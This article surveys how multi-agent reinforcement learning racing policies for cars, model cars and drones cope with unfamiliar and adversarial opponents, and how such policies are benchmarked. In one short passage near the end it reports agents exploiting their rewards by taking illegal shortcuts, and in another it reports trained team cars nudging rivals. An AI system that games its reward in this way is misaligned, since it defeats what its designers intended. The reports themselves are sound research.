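# Robustness of multi-agent reinforcement learning policies to adversarial opponents in competitive driving, and how it is benchmarked

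## Racing as a game between learning drivers

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several computer-controlled agents in a shared environment, where each improves by trial and error while the others are improving too. Researchers have used it to race simulated cars, model cars about a tenth of full size, and small quadrotor drones. It suits racing because a driver has to lap quickly while also passing, defending against and avoiding cars whose next moves it doesn't know in advance. However, a driver trained against one group of rivals may learn that group's habits and do badly against others. The study of robustness covers how badly it does and how to measure this, using terms from both machine learning and game theory.

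### Learning to drive from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward, many times a second. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and the goal is a policy that maximizes the expected return (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Most racing studies also multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts just over a third as much as an immediate one.

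One example is the model-car policy in *Autonomous overtaking trajectory optimization using reinforcement learning and opponent pose estimation* (Cihlar, Šiktar and colleagues, 2026). The policy receives laser distance readings, the motion of both cars and the next ten points of each car's racing line. It outputs a steering angle and a speed of up to 3 metres per second. Its reward is the sum of seven terms, including progress along the track and a penalty for collisions.

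Most of the studies that follow train their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO runs the current policy for a while and estimates an advantage *A* for every action taken, which is how much better the outcome was than the policy's usual result from that situation. It then makes several passes over this batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering that of the rest. Repeated passes over the same data can change the policy too much, so PPO tracks the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), typically with ε = 0.2. At that setting, once an action with positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was under the old policy, raising its probability further does not increase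 this objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on single agents. The simplest way to use it in a race is independent PPO, where each driver runs its own learner and treats the other drivers as part of the environment.

### The return depends on everyone

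The scenery is learning too, and the Markov game is the standard model for that. It consists of a set of states (where all the cars are and how they are moving), a set of actions and a reward function for each driver, and a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everybody's actions together. Santara, Rudra and colleagues (2020), in *MADRaS*, built a car-driving simulator directly on this definition, with separate actions and rewards for each car. If π_i is the policy of driver *i* and π_−i stands for the policies of all the others, the return of driver *i* is

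$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n)\right]$$

The second argument of J_i is the source of nearly every difficulty in this field. Murphy writes out what the world looks like from one driver's seat:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a^j \mid s)$$

For driver *i*, the other drivers' policies are part of the transition rule. Replacing those drivers changes how the environment responds to driver *i*, even if the track, tyres and engine stay the same. A completion rate or win rate therefore depends on both the policy and the drivers it raced against, and is incomplete if reported without them.

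In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained four racing quadrotors together with independent PPO. The four avoided collisions almost perfectly when racing one another, because they had learned compatible racing lines. When each policy raced against copies of itself, race completion, the share of the race a pilot covers before finishing or crashing out, fell to about 60%. None of the policies had trained against a copy of itself, and two drones that take the same line through a gate at the same time will collide there.

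### What a driver can see

In Murphy's formula, each policy takes the full state as input. Real cars cannot observe the full state, so the partially observed version of the game gives each driver only its own observations. Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) restricted these observations heavily in *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*. Their model car, trained with an algorithm other than PPO, receives only its own speed, its steering angle and ten distances from a lidar, a laser scanner that sweeps 270 degrees around the car. Each distance is an average over part of the sweep. The input does not label whether a short distance is to a rival or a wall, and it does not include the rival's speed. The team left this information out deliberately because a car in a competition would not have it either.

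More sensing helps but introduces its own errors. Cihlar and colleagues give their policy an estimate of the opponent's position. They found that lidar alone can start tracking the wrong object, so they added a camera to identify which cluster of laser points is the other car. Geles and colleagues supplied the relative position and velocity of every rival from a motion-capture system and used a recurrent network that can carry information from one moment to the next. Even then, the rival's policy stays hidden, and this matters most here because two opponents in the same place at the same speed look identical until one of them brakes.

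### Cooperative, competitive and adversarial objectives

Opponents also differ in their objectives. In a race between two cars, let p_1 and p_2 be the progress each makes in a time step, let *c* be 1 if they collide in that step and 0 otherwise, and let *l* be +1 when car 1 leads and −1 when it trails. The weight *k* sets the penalty for a collision, and *w* sets the value of leading.

Cooperative cars share one reward:

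$$R_1 = R_2 = p_1 + p_2 - kc$$

Competitive cars each want to get ahead, and each pays for a crash:

$$R_1 = p_1 + wl - kc, \qquad R_2 = p_2 - wl - kc$$

With an adversarial car 2, car 1 keeps its racing reward and car 2 receives the negative of it:

$$R_2 = -R_1 = -p_1 - wl + kc$$

The sign in front of *kc* has flipped. For a competitor a collision is a cost, and for an adversary it is income.

Published racing rewards are mostly competitive, but how much they depend on the rival varies widely. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025), a drone earns 10 points for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing it while behind and 50 for finishing the lap first. It loses 2 points for a terminal crash, along with the rewards for any gates it would have passed afterwards. Pasumarti and colleagues call the second drone the "adversary",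 but it earns the same racing reward as the first, so it is a competitor by the definitions above. Steiner and colleagues tried an overtaking bonus but dropped it because the car then drove poorly whenever no opponent was directly in front. Their final reward is for progress, with reductions for sharp steering and for coming too close to obstacles, and a penalty of 25 for any collision, so their car overtakes only because slower cars are in its way.

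### Why a crash stops racing from being zero-sum

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Racing is partly zero-sum. Cihlar and colleagues give +1 to the car in front and −1 to the car behind, so these rewards sum to zero whoever leads. The game as a whole is not zero-sum, because a collision term penalizes both cars.

Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, worked through a small case with two miniature cars on a stretch of track 95 centimetres long. Each car picks a path. Its payoff is its progress in metres, or −1 if the cars collide, or −10 if it leaves the track. Without the paths that leave the track, four outcomes remain (leader's payoff first):

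| | Follower goes left | Follower goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes left | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| Leader goes straight | 0.88, 0.81 | −1, −1 |

The drivers' payoffs add up to between 1.64 and 1.69 in three cells and to −2 in the fourth, so both drivers want to avoid the fourth. The table has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither driver can improve on by changing course alone. Either the leader goes straight and the follower goes around, or the leader moves over and the follower goes straight. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way. If each assumes it will get the outcome it prefers, both go straight and crash.

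Liniger and Lygeros choose between the two equilibria with a "rule of the road" that favours the leader. Learning drivers have no such rule. Two drivers that train together can settle on either equilibrium, and both are good, but one of them may later race a driver whose pair settled on the other. They can then crash even if neither is slow, careless or hostile. This example is simplified to two choices per car, but it shows how a policy can be excellent against its training partners and bad against unfamiliar opponents.

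### Robust against whom?

Since the return depends on the opponents, "robust" means little until somebody says which opponents. Let S(π, o) be the expected score of policy π against opponent *o*, for instance race completion averaged over starting positions, and let O be a named set of *n* opponents. Three quantities are useful:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o \in O} S(\pi, o), \qquad \text{worst} = \min_{o \in O} S(\pi, o), \qquad \text{gap} = S(\pi, \text{familiar}) - \min_{o \in O} S(\pi, o)$$

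"Familiar" opponents are those from training. Suppose a policy completes 98% of the race against familiar opponents, and 95%, 90% and 40% against three unfamiliar ones. Its average against the unfamiliar opponents is 75%, its worst score is 40%, and the gap between its familiar score and its worst score is 58 points. The average might matter to someone choosing a car for a league season, but someone who has to share a track with the car should probably look at the worst score and the gap.

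The choice of opponents matters as much as the formula. In simulation, the car trained by Steiner and colleagues passed its opponent in 88% of 300 attempts, split evenly among three opponents: a scripted car that steers for the widest gap, a learned policy that had trained alone, and a copy of itself. That is a decent average over a named set, but every opponent had a top speed of 1.5 metres per second against the learner's 2, and none was trying to cause a crash. The figure is therefore evidence of robustness only to slower cars that are trying to race.

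### Best response and exploitability

Adding opponents to a set can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged. If the set contains every possible opponent, the minimum comes from a best response, which is the policy that earns a player the most against a fixed opponent. The best response therefore depends on the player's objective. If the leader in the table always goes straight, a competitor's best response is to go left and earn 0.81, while an adversary's is to go straight too and hit the leader.

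Exploitability puts a number on this for two-player zero-sum games. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it through the value of the game, v*, which is what a player can guarantee with optimal play. A policy falls short of that by

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi, \pi')$$

and exploitability averages this shortfall over the two seats. The table gives a worked case if the follower becomes a pure adversary and receives the negative of the leader's payoff. By going left, the leader secures 0.83 whatever the follower does, and no choice guarantees more, so v* = 0.83. For a leader that always goes straight, the worst case is −1 and the shortfall is 1.83. For one that always goes left it is zero. That safety has a price: against any follower that would rather not crash, the cautious leader gives away five centimetres of progress every time. Liniger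 and Lygeros make the same point about planning for the worst case in racing, where the resulting style can easily be too defensive.

Computing an exact best response in a realistic race is infeasible because it requires searching through every way the game could go. That search is already infeasible in no-limit poker, which has roughly 10^160 decision points, and a car's steering is continuous. Researchers can instead freeze the policy under test, which turns the game into a single-agent problem, and train an opponent against it. In two small card and dice games where the exact answer is available, the neural-network opponents of Timbers and colleagues found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. A learned attacker therefore gives a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, and a better attacker may succeed where it fails.

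Ordinary matches can understate how exploitable a policy is. One of the poker policies in the same study lost 0.72 per game to a strong general player, but about 2.2 per game, averaged over the two seats, to an opponent trained specifically against it. Exploitability scores also have a limitation. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line gets the same score as a program that always resigns, the worst possible. How much training an attacker needs is therefore worth reporting alongside how much it wins.

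The definition is even harder to apply to racing. Geles and colleagues note that the strong worst-case guarantees of equilibrium play hold in two-player zero-sum games but not in games with more players. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, add that in a partly collaborative activity such as driving, even the optimal policy may be exploitable, since driving well involves relying on others not to swerve into you. Without a clear v* to subtract from, researchers can still measure how much the victim's score falls when an adversary replaces a normal opponent.

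### An adversary that can only drive

Much of the research on attacking learned policies assumes an attacker who can alter the victim's inputs, adding noise chosen to make the policy misinterpret a camera image. Gleave and colleagues, working with simulated humanoid robots, proposed a more physical threat in which the adversary controls only its own body. It can query the victim's policy for actions without limit but cannot see the network's weights, and it can influence what the victim observes only through its own movements. In their example, another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records but cannot alter arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear.

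In racing, an attacker with access to the sensor data could delete a car from the lidar scan, but an adversary driving a car can affect the scan only by moving its own car. That car has the same engine, grip and track limits as the others, and it usually has to get close to its victim to have any effect. The adversaries of interest here are the ones that drive, and any weakness they find could also be exposed accidentally by an ordinary opponent.

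## How training partners shape a racing policy

A racing policy learns only from the situations in its training races, and the other cars create most of these. Training regimes differ in how many drivers learn at once, how many are frozen (their networks no longer change), and whose experience updates which network. These choices determine the range of rivals a policy meets before testing.

### Alone on the track

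The simplest training setup has one learner and no opponents. The car's driving data update both the policy and a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Because no other car appears in the data, training cannot reward giving way to one. Geles and colleagues trained drones alone as a baseline, and these were the fastest over a lap but the most likely to crash when flying with others.

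Multi-agent projects often keep solo driving as a first stage. Geles and colleagues begin with rivals that the learner can neither see nor hit, and make them solid later in training. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) mixed empty-track runs with races against up to 19 of the built-in drivers of Gran Turismo 7, a PlayStation racing game. These drivers follow a scripted controller and never learn, so the team varied their cars' engine power and weight by up to 25% in either direction to make them less alike. In four-lap test races, the agent started last of 20 cars and consistently won. However, its opponents were the same built-in drivers, so an agent that had only learned this controller's weaknesses could also have won.

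### Learning at the same time

Independent learners all train at the same time, with no policy frozen. Geles and colleagues train four drones together, each with its own policy and critic that learn only from that drone's experience. Pasumarti and colleagues train two drones, also with separate networks, but each critic receives the state of both drones. This gives the policies no extra information in a race, because only training uses the critics.

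When Pasumarti and colleagues trained two drones to race each other, the drones alternated in earning the higher reward. At the end, the team kept the drone with the higher total reward and discarded the other. This is a sensible way to pick the stronger racer, but that drone has practised against only one opponent, though at every stage of that opponent's learning.

### A corner with two lines

A small example shows what can go wrong. Two cars reach a corner side by side, and each takes either the inside or the outside line without knowing the other's choice. If they take different lines, both get through and each scores 1. If they take the same line, they crash and each scores 0. Let *p* be the probability that the first car goes inside and *q* the probability that the second one does. The score is then

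$$S(p, q) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

As with the two miniature cars of Liniger and Lygeros, there are two safe arrangements, and a pair that trains together can settle on either. Such an arbitrary habit, which works only if the others share it, is a convention. If the first car has learned to go inside (*p* = 1) and its partner to go outside (*q* = 0), the pair scores 1 every time.

The first car's score changes when it faces a different partner. Against a copy of itself, it scores 0 because both cars go inside and crash. A car from another training run is equally likely to have learned either habit, so the first car scores 0.5 on average against such cars. An adversary that copies the first car's line reduces its score to 0. A car that picks its line with a coin toss (*p* = ½) scores 0.5 against all of these partners, because the formula then gives ½ for any *q*.

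| Second car | First car always goes inside | First car tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained partner, always outside | 1 | 0.5 |
| The first car's own copy | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car with a random convention | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adversary that aims for the same line | 0 | 0.5 |

In this corner, an adversary that knows *p* can choose *q* to lower the score to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This worst case is highest, at 0.5, for a driver that tosses a coin (*p* = 0.5). A driver can score perfectly with a partner only when *p* is 0 or 1, and an adversary can then lower its score to 0.

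A perfect record with partners does not always signal weakness. If the corner were wide enough for both cars on either line, the same pair would still score 1, and its worst case would also be 1. The record is the same in the narrow and wide corners, so it does not reveal the worst case. It measures the score at one value of *q*, while the worst case depends on all the others.

The coin-tosser's guarantee holds only if the adversary commits to a line before it sees the result of the toss. A car following close behind can often wait to see which line the coin-tosser takes, and could then copy it. Watching also helps honest drivers, because a car that sees its rival commit to the inside can go outside and score 1, which is better than tossing a coin.

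Two cars trained together do not have to be teammates to learn compatible racing lines. Geles and colleagues' co-trained drones learned such lines while each maximised its own return.

### Copies, old copies and a league

In self-play, a policy trains against a copy of itself. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which one copy learns only from its own experience while the other stays frozen inside the environment. When the learner stops improving, its weights replace those of the frozen copy and a new round begins.

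In the corner, this procedure cycles between two policies. If the frozen copy always goes inside, the best reply is always to go outside. Once the policy that goes outside becomes the frozen opponent, the best reply is to go inside again, and further rounds repeat the swap.

Fictitious self-play avoids this by keeping the old copies as opponents. Geles and colleagues saved a checkpoint, a frozen copy of the policy, every 100 training iterations and had about 55 by the end. The learner meets the *k*th checkpoint with a probability proportional to *k*^0.9, so in a pool of 55 the newest comes up about 37 times as often as the oldest. The old checkpoints stay in the pool so that the learner does not forget how to deal with weaker driving.

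Training against a pool also changes what is worth learning. Suppose half the cars in the pool take the inside of the corner and half take the outside. Always choosing the same line scores 0.5, as does choosing at random. The learner can do better only by watching where the other car is heading. Against a single partner that always takes the same line, watching adds nothing, because a fixed response already scores perfectly. This is probably the best argument for varied opponents, but it depends on the other car's direction becoming clear early enough for the learner to react.

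Old checkpoints all come from one training run and are likely to drive in similar ways, so a league adds opponents from outside that run. In the league of Geles and colleagues, the learner races opponents from its own history 75% of the time. Otherwise it races policies from a fixed pool of 20, made up of four solo-trained policies and sixteen snapshots of drones that had trained together as independent learners. All 20 are frozen, and only one drone learns.

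### GT Sophy and the driver who brakes early

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, built GT Sophy, an agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport, and found that self-play, in which it raced only copies of itself, prepared it badly for racing people. A person entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. If the agent is following and has only ever seen its own braking point, it runs into the back of the other car and the stewards penalise it. A driver can therefore be penalised because of an opponent's poor move, whereas in chess or Go such a move can only help the other player.

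Wurman and colleagues trained their agent against a mix of agents from earlier experiments and the game's own, slower drivers. To check that the mix mattered, they trained alternative versions and ran each in four-against-four races with copies of the final agent. The version trained only against the built-in drivers was too aggressive, while one trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. Tougher training partners therefore don't necessarily produce a better agent, at least when it has to win cleanly.

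Some situations rarely arise unless the opponent cooperates. To pass by slingshot, a car must follow in a rival's slipstream on a long straight, which may happen a few times in a race or never. If the rival always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a person can easily block it by driving on the left. A retired competitive player helped the team list the situations most likely to decide a race. The team then set these up in training, using simple scripted controllers to hold opponents on chosen lines, such as the left side of the straight. They also fixed the share of each situation in every batch of training data, because skills otherwise tended to fade between rounds of training.

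Sporting behaviour needed its own rewards. The game records when two cars touch but not who was at fault, which human stewards judge by context. When the team tried to include blame in the reward, the stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. For the final races, the team penalised GT Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it. Hitting a car in front added a further penalty proportional to the square of the speed difference. On Sarthe, the fastest track, raising the general penalty made the agent timid, so the team instead added a penalty for unsporting contact. This covered rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, and any collision in a curve unless another car had hit GT Sophy from behind.

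The start at Sarthe shows how much an agent's driving etiquette can depend on its opponents. Eight GT Sophy cars might get through the first chicane fairly smoothly, but starts against people were always chaotic. The team eventually used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres. Even so, the GT Sophy car in pole position collided with a human driver in that chicane and fell to last place, then recovered to win.

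Four GT Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, and won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the team improved the opponent population, the training scenarios, the network, the inputs and the rewards. The turnaround is therefore weak evidence that training against mixed opponents helps, and the separate comparison of training partners is better evidence.

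### Admitting only strong opponents

GT Sophy's developers chose its opponents by hand, whereas Fieni and colleagues used a rule to choose opponents for their Formula 1 agents. Each of these agents acts as a team's race strategist, not its driver, and decides once a lap how much fuel and battery energy to spend and whether to stop for new tyres. A strategy trained without opponents makes a basic decision and stays frozen during multi-agent training. That training changes only a second module, which sees some information about the rival and adds a correction to the basic decision.

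At first the only opponent is the solo strategy. The learner's policy joins the pool when its Elo rating, a running score based on wins and losses, exceeds that of the current best agent by 10 points. At least 50 episodes must then pass before another policy can join, so that one run of good results does not fill the pool with near-identical agents. In each episode, the learner races an opponent chosen at random from the top-ranked few. Training stops when the learner no longer improves against any of them.

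This rule would exclude the slow, imprecise drivers that Wurman and colleagues deliberately included in GT Sophy's training mix. That may do little harm in a strategy game where a rival can slow an agent but cannot hit it, though it looks riskier for a policy that steers. The reported results do not settle this. The best agent beat the three next-ranked ones, but all four came from the same training process, so the races show that training made progress but not how the winner would do against a strategy developed elsewhere.

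Fieni and colleagues also rejected rewarding agents only for winning, because it made training unstable and encouraged agents to focus on interfering with each other. Their reward combines a bonus for winning with a bonus each lap for being ahead that grows with the lead.

### Racing in teams

Team racing mixes cooperation and competition. The usual approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a value function takes in the actions of all teammates and learns from a reward for the team's result. In the race, each car acts on its own observations. Teammates often share a policy network, so every car's experience updates the same weights.

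Werner, Seyde and colleagues, in *Dynamic Multi-Team Racing*, applied this to two-against-two races between cars a tenth of full size, where a team's rank is that of its better-placed car. A high-level network picks a goal on the track every two seconds, and a low-level network steers towards it 20 times a second. The high-level reward depends mainly on whether the team is in first place, with small terms for overtaking and for the car's own rank. For two teammates with choices a_1 and a_2 in situation *s*, the team's value is an average of separate terms:

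$$Q(s, a_1, a_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Q_1(s, a_1) + Q_2(s, a_2)\right]$$

Since each term contains only one car's choice, each car can maximise its own term and the combination is still the best one for the team. The same property prevents an average of this form from representing the corner example. The average would need the two crash outcomes to add up to the same total as the two safe ones, but the crash outcomes add up to 0 and the safe ones to 2. It can represent "car 1 inside, car 2 outside" as the best plan, but that plan is a convention.

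The low-level network first trained against scripted cars that follow a reference path. The two networks then took turns learning against a mixture of the team's old checkpoints and the same scripted cars. For comparison, Werner and colleagues also trained a team of independent learners, whose high-level value functions were independent of each other. In simulation, the jointly trained team won 79% of races against the scripted cars and 69% against the independent learners according to the main text, but a figure caption reverses these two figures. On real model cars, it won every race against the independent learners when one of its cars started first, and 80% when an opponent did. Against a pair of cars that planned their path by predicting everyone's motion, it won 92% of races when one of its cars started first and 63% when an opponent did.

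The cars learned to work as a team, with one dropping back to block both opponents while its teammate pulled away. They also learned to nudge opponents out of the way from behind, and against the planning cars they averaged 1.0 collisions per car in each race, compared with 0.25 for their opponents. The rewards may explain this. A team reward gives a car reason to avoid hindering only the cars whose results count towards that reward. The high-level reward contains no collision penalty, and the low-level reward gives a collision a weight of 0.005, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

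Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Control for Cooperative Teams in Competitive Autonomous Racing*, write the balance between self and team as a number, ζ, between 0 and 1. If T_1 and T_2 are the finishing times of a car and its teammate, and T_3 and T_4 those of their rivals, car 1 tries to minimise

$$T_1 + \zeta T_2 - (1+\zeta)\,\frac{T_3 + T_4}{2}$$

If letting a teammate past adds two seconds to car 1's time, takes three off the teammate's, and leaves the rivals' times unchanged, the objective changes by 2 − 3ζ. Giving way is then worthwhile only if ζ is above two thirds.

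Thakkar and colleagues ran two-against-two races in a kart simulator. Their planner searches through possible lanes and speeds for the next eight checkpoints, and a learned driver or a mathematical controller follows the plan. The learned drivers are rewarded for reaching checkpoints early and share part of that reward with their teammates. The researchers compared the planner with a fixed racing line, and with a learned driver that used neither. Each of the five teams ran 384 races and could earn at most 17.5 points per race.

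| Team | Wins | Points per race |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with learned driver | 254 | 14.93 |
| Learned driver alone | 224 | 13.20 |
| Fixed line with learned driver | 175 | 13.51 |
| Planner with mathematical controller | 175 | 12.89 |
| Fixed line with mathematical controller | 132 | 12.56 |

The learned drivers that followed a fixed line often collided with their own teammates because both cars headed for the same piece of track. The planner helped by finding a different line when a teammate was already using the best one. All the learned drivers had trained only on oval tracks, and the one without a planner won most of its races on the oval. Part of the planner's lead therefore comes from the unfamiliar track rather than from unfamiliar drivers.

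### Does cooperation or competition make the difference?

None of these studies isolates the effect of cooperative versus competitive training on the same task, and a brief literature search found no other racing study that does. Werner and colleagues come fairly close by comparing jointly and independently trained teams, but the two versions differ in how the value function divides up the team's result, and both still compete against another team. Thakkar and colleagues could test the effect by varying their parameter ζ, but their experiments do not vary it.

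Pasumarti and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained one drone with a rival and another without, using the same reward formula, and then raced them. The drone trained with a rival won 91% of its simulated races on average, across four track layouts and three opposing policies. It beat the solo-trained drone in only 62% of races on the simpler track. On the harder track with obstacles, the solo-trained drone finished none of its 50 three-lap runs. This is good evidence that training with a rival can help, but it doesn't show whether a cooperative partner would have helped as much or more.

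A direct test would keep the track, vehicles, observations and learning algorithm the same and change only the weight on the other driver's result. It would need several training runs at each weight, because a single pair might happen to settle on a convention that suits the test opponents. Each driver would then race its own training partner, partners from other runs, and an adversary trained against it.

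## How racing policies are benchmarked

A racing benchmark is a fixed set of races and a rule for scoring them. It specifies the track and simulator (or real cars), the opponents, the starting grid, the number of races and the score. The opponents matter most for robustness, because the races can't expose a weakness against a kind of driver they don't include. The other parts can also hide a weakness. For example, a car that starts in front and pulls away hardly interacts with its opponents.

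### Platforms and the opponents they come with

F1TENTH, now also called RoboRacer, is a class of one-tenth-scale electric cars that cost about $5,000 each to build from off-the-shelf parts. University teams race them at robotics conferences. Baumann, Ghignone and colleagues (2024), whose team has won the competition several times, describe the format in *ForzaETH Race Stack*. After practice and solo time trials, the cars race one against one in a knockout tournament. Each match is the best of three heats, and the first car to complete ten laps wins the heat.

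The two cars start on opposite sides of the track, so a car can win without passing anyone. A faster car that catches its rival and follows it has covered half a lap more, so it completes its ten laps first. Baumann and colleagues note that a car could win every race against slower opponents by switching off overtaking and following two metres behind. A win rate in this format therefore measures speed more than the ability to deal with another driver.

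Outside competitions, F1TENTH researchers choose their own opponents and often their own simulator. In *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Trumpp and colleagues (2024) listed the simulator and comparison methods used for each of about thirty approaches, and concluded that the field is too fragmented for easy comparison. Two of the listed planners were designed for racing other cars, and neither had a comparison method. The survey's own benchmark ranks methods by lap time, which needs no opponent.

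Gran Turismo 7 has built-in opponents that use model predictive control, which means they repeatedly simulate a short stretch ahead and follow the best plan. Every laboratory with access to the game gets the same opponents, so results are easier to compare than in F1TENTH. But the game runs only in real time, and Lee and colleagues needed 20 consoles to collect their training data.

Three other platforms are simulators. *Deep Latent Competition* (Schwarting, Seyde and colleagues, 2021) introduced MultiCarRacing, an image-based racing benchmark. The paper's drivers learn by self-play, mostly in races that a neural network generates after learning how the game behaves. TORCS is an older open-source racing game in which researchers were already training overtaking controllers in 2010. MADRaS, by Santara and colleagues, extends TORCS to several learning cars.

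| Platform | Opponents it supplies |
|---|---|
| F1TENTH / RoboRacer | Other teams' cars in competitions; otherwise whatever the researcher chooses |
| Gran Turismo 7 | The game's built-in drivers, up to 19 at a time |
| MultiCarRacing | Other learning drivers |
| TORCS | Programmed drivers that come with the game |
| MADRaS | Other learning drivers, and traffic cars that the researcher programs |

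None of these platforms comes with an adversary. A researcher who wants one has to train it.

### Slow cars on a fixed line

Researchers often use scripted opponents and slow them down so that the policy being tested can overtake them. *RaceMOP* (Trumpp, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) does this with simulated F1TENTH cars. Its policy learns to correct the commands of a hand-written planner, which steers away from nearby obstacles and towards the most distant gap. The opponents follow a precomputed racing line and never react to the car behind them. Their planned speed was multiplied by 0.70, 0.75 or 0.80, chosen at random for each training episode, and by 0.75 for all nine opponents in the main tests.

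The team tested five separately trained policies on 12 tracks, in episodes of up to two laps from varying starting positions. On the eight tracks used in training, the policies crashed in 0.33% of their overtaking attempts, compared with 23.55% for the hand-written planner alone. On the four new tracks, they crashed in 0.42%. These results show that the policies can pass slow, predictable cars, even on tracks they have never seen. But only the tracks were new. The opponents drove as they had in training, at a speed from the middle of the training range.

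In an extra test with the factor raised to 0.85, the crash rate rose to 0.86%, which is still low but more than double the original rate. The policy sometimes began a pass with too small a speed advantage, and the opponent cut across the corner before the pass was complete. A defending opponent could presumably cause this more often. Trumpp and colleagues assume that no opponent defends its position or tries to overtake their car, and they recommend testing with more varied behaviour.

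Two studies of real F1TENTH cars used similar opponents. Both tested programmed planners rather than learned policies, but they show what kind of opponent is normal on this platform.

| Study | How the opponent drives | Opponent's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trumpp and colleagues | Computed racing line | 75% in the main tests, 85% in an extra one |
| Baumann and colleagues | Same racing line as the tested car | 66%, 73% and 80% |
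| Baumann and colleagues | A different racing line | 66%, 73%, 80% and 86% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Steers for the largest gap | About 79% |
| Imholz and colleagues | Racing line, shortest path, centre line, or largest gap | 75% to 78% |

The percentages for the real cars are relative to the tested car's pace, whereas those for RaceMOP are relative to the planned speed of the racing line. Either way, the speed differences are large. If the tested car completes a lap in 90 seconds, an opponent at 75% of its speed needs two minutes, so the tested car gains a full lap on it every four laps. The opponents that Steiner and colleagues used were slower by the same ratio.

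Baumann and colleagues gave each pairing ten laps and recorded whether their car got past. It passed every opponent driving at 66% and 73% of its pace. At 80%, it passed the opponent on a different racing line but lacked the speed to pass the one on its own line. At 86%, it collided with the opponent. They advise against trying to overtake a car faster than 80% of one's own pace.

*M-Predictive Spliner* (Imholz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest opponent speed at which its car could still overtake. This was between 75% and 78% of the car's own pace for all four driving styles. Reporting this limit seems better than reporting a success rate at a preset speed, because it shows when the car can no longer overtake.

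They also reported a success rate, for which they ran each test at the highest passable speed until the car had completed five overtakes, and counted the crashes. Their planner averaged 91.65% over the four driving styles, compared with 81.53% for its predecessor. One crash in a test gives a success rate of 83.3%, and two give 71.4%. The averages therefore imply that the new planner crashed twice in 22 attempts and the old one five times in 25, so the ten-point improvement reflects a difference of three crashes.

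### From last place against 19 built-in drivers

In Gran Turismo 7, researchers usually make the race harder by starting the agent at the back. Lee and colleagues ran 500 four-lap races with each final version of the network. Their main score was the winning margin, the distance to the best rival when the agent finishes, because the agent won from last place too consistently for its finishing place to be informative. They also recorded car collision time, the total time the agent spent touching other cars.

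The team varied the rivals' cars in training but turned that variation off for the test, so the opponents were more alike in the test than in training. That does no harm when measuring speed, but a robustness test would use opponents that vary more than those in training.

Each training run produces many saved versions of the network. The team chose the one with the largest winning margin among those whose collision time was below the worst recorded by a human champion in the same races. On the fast Sarthe track, the chosen agent still generally spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did. The human drivers had three trials per track and could restart if they spun out, so their results leave out some of their failures.

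Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used nearly the same race to test agents trained on reward functions written by a language model. They gave the model a one-sentence instruction to win races while obeying the rules and being sporting. They trained an agent on each reward function, had a second model pick the best agent from data and video, and gave a person's comments to the first model for the next round. The benchmark was whether the final agents could match GT Sophy.

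Their test was 100 four-lap races from last place against 19 built-in drivers, on a different track with a different car. This time the built-in drivers were harder to beat. Even the best new agent finished an average of 243 metres behind the leader, compared with 318 for GT Sophy and 549 for a human expert. Four laps were apparently too few to pass the whole field. Calling the built-in drivers weak or strong is therefore risky without giving the car, track and race length.

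Some agents took illegal shortcuts, so Ma and colleagues set limits on collision time and time spent off the course instead of comparing speed alone. They trained GT Sophy five times and set each limit at the highest value among the five agents. They treated any agent that exceeded either limit as finishing last. Every GT Sophy agent passes by definition, and the team acknowledges that this biases the evaluation in GT Sophy's favour.

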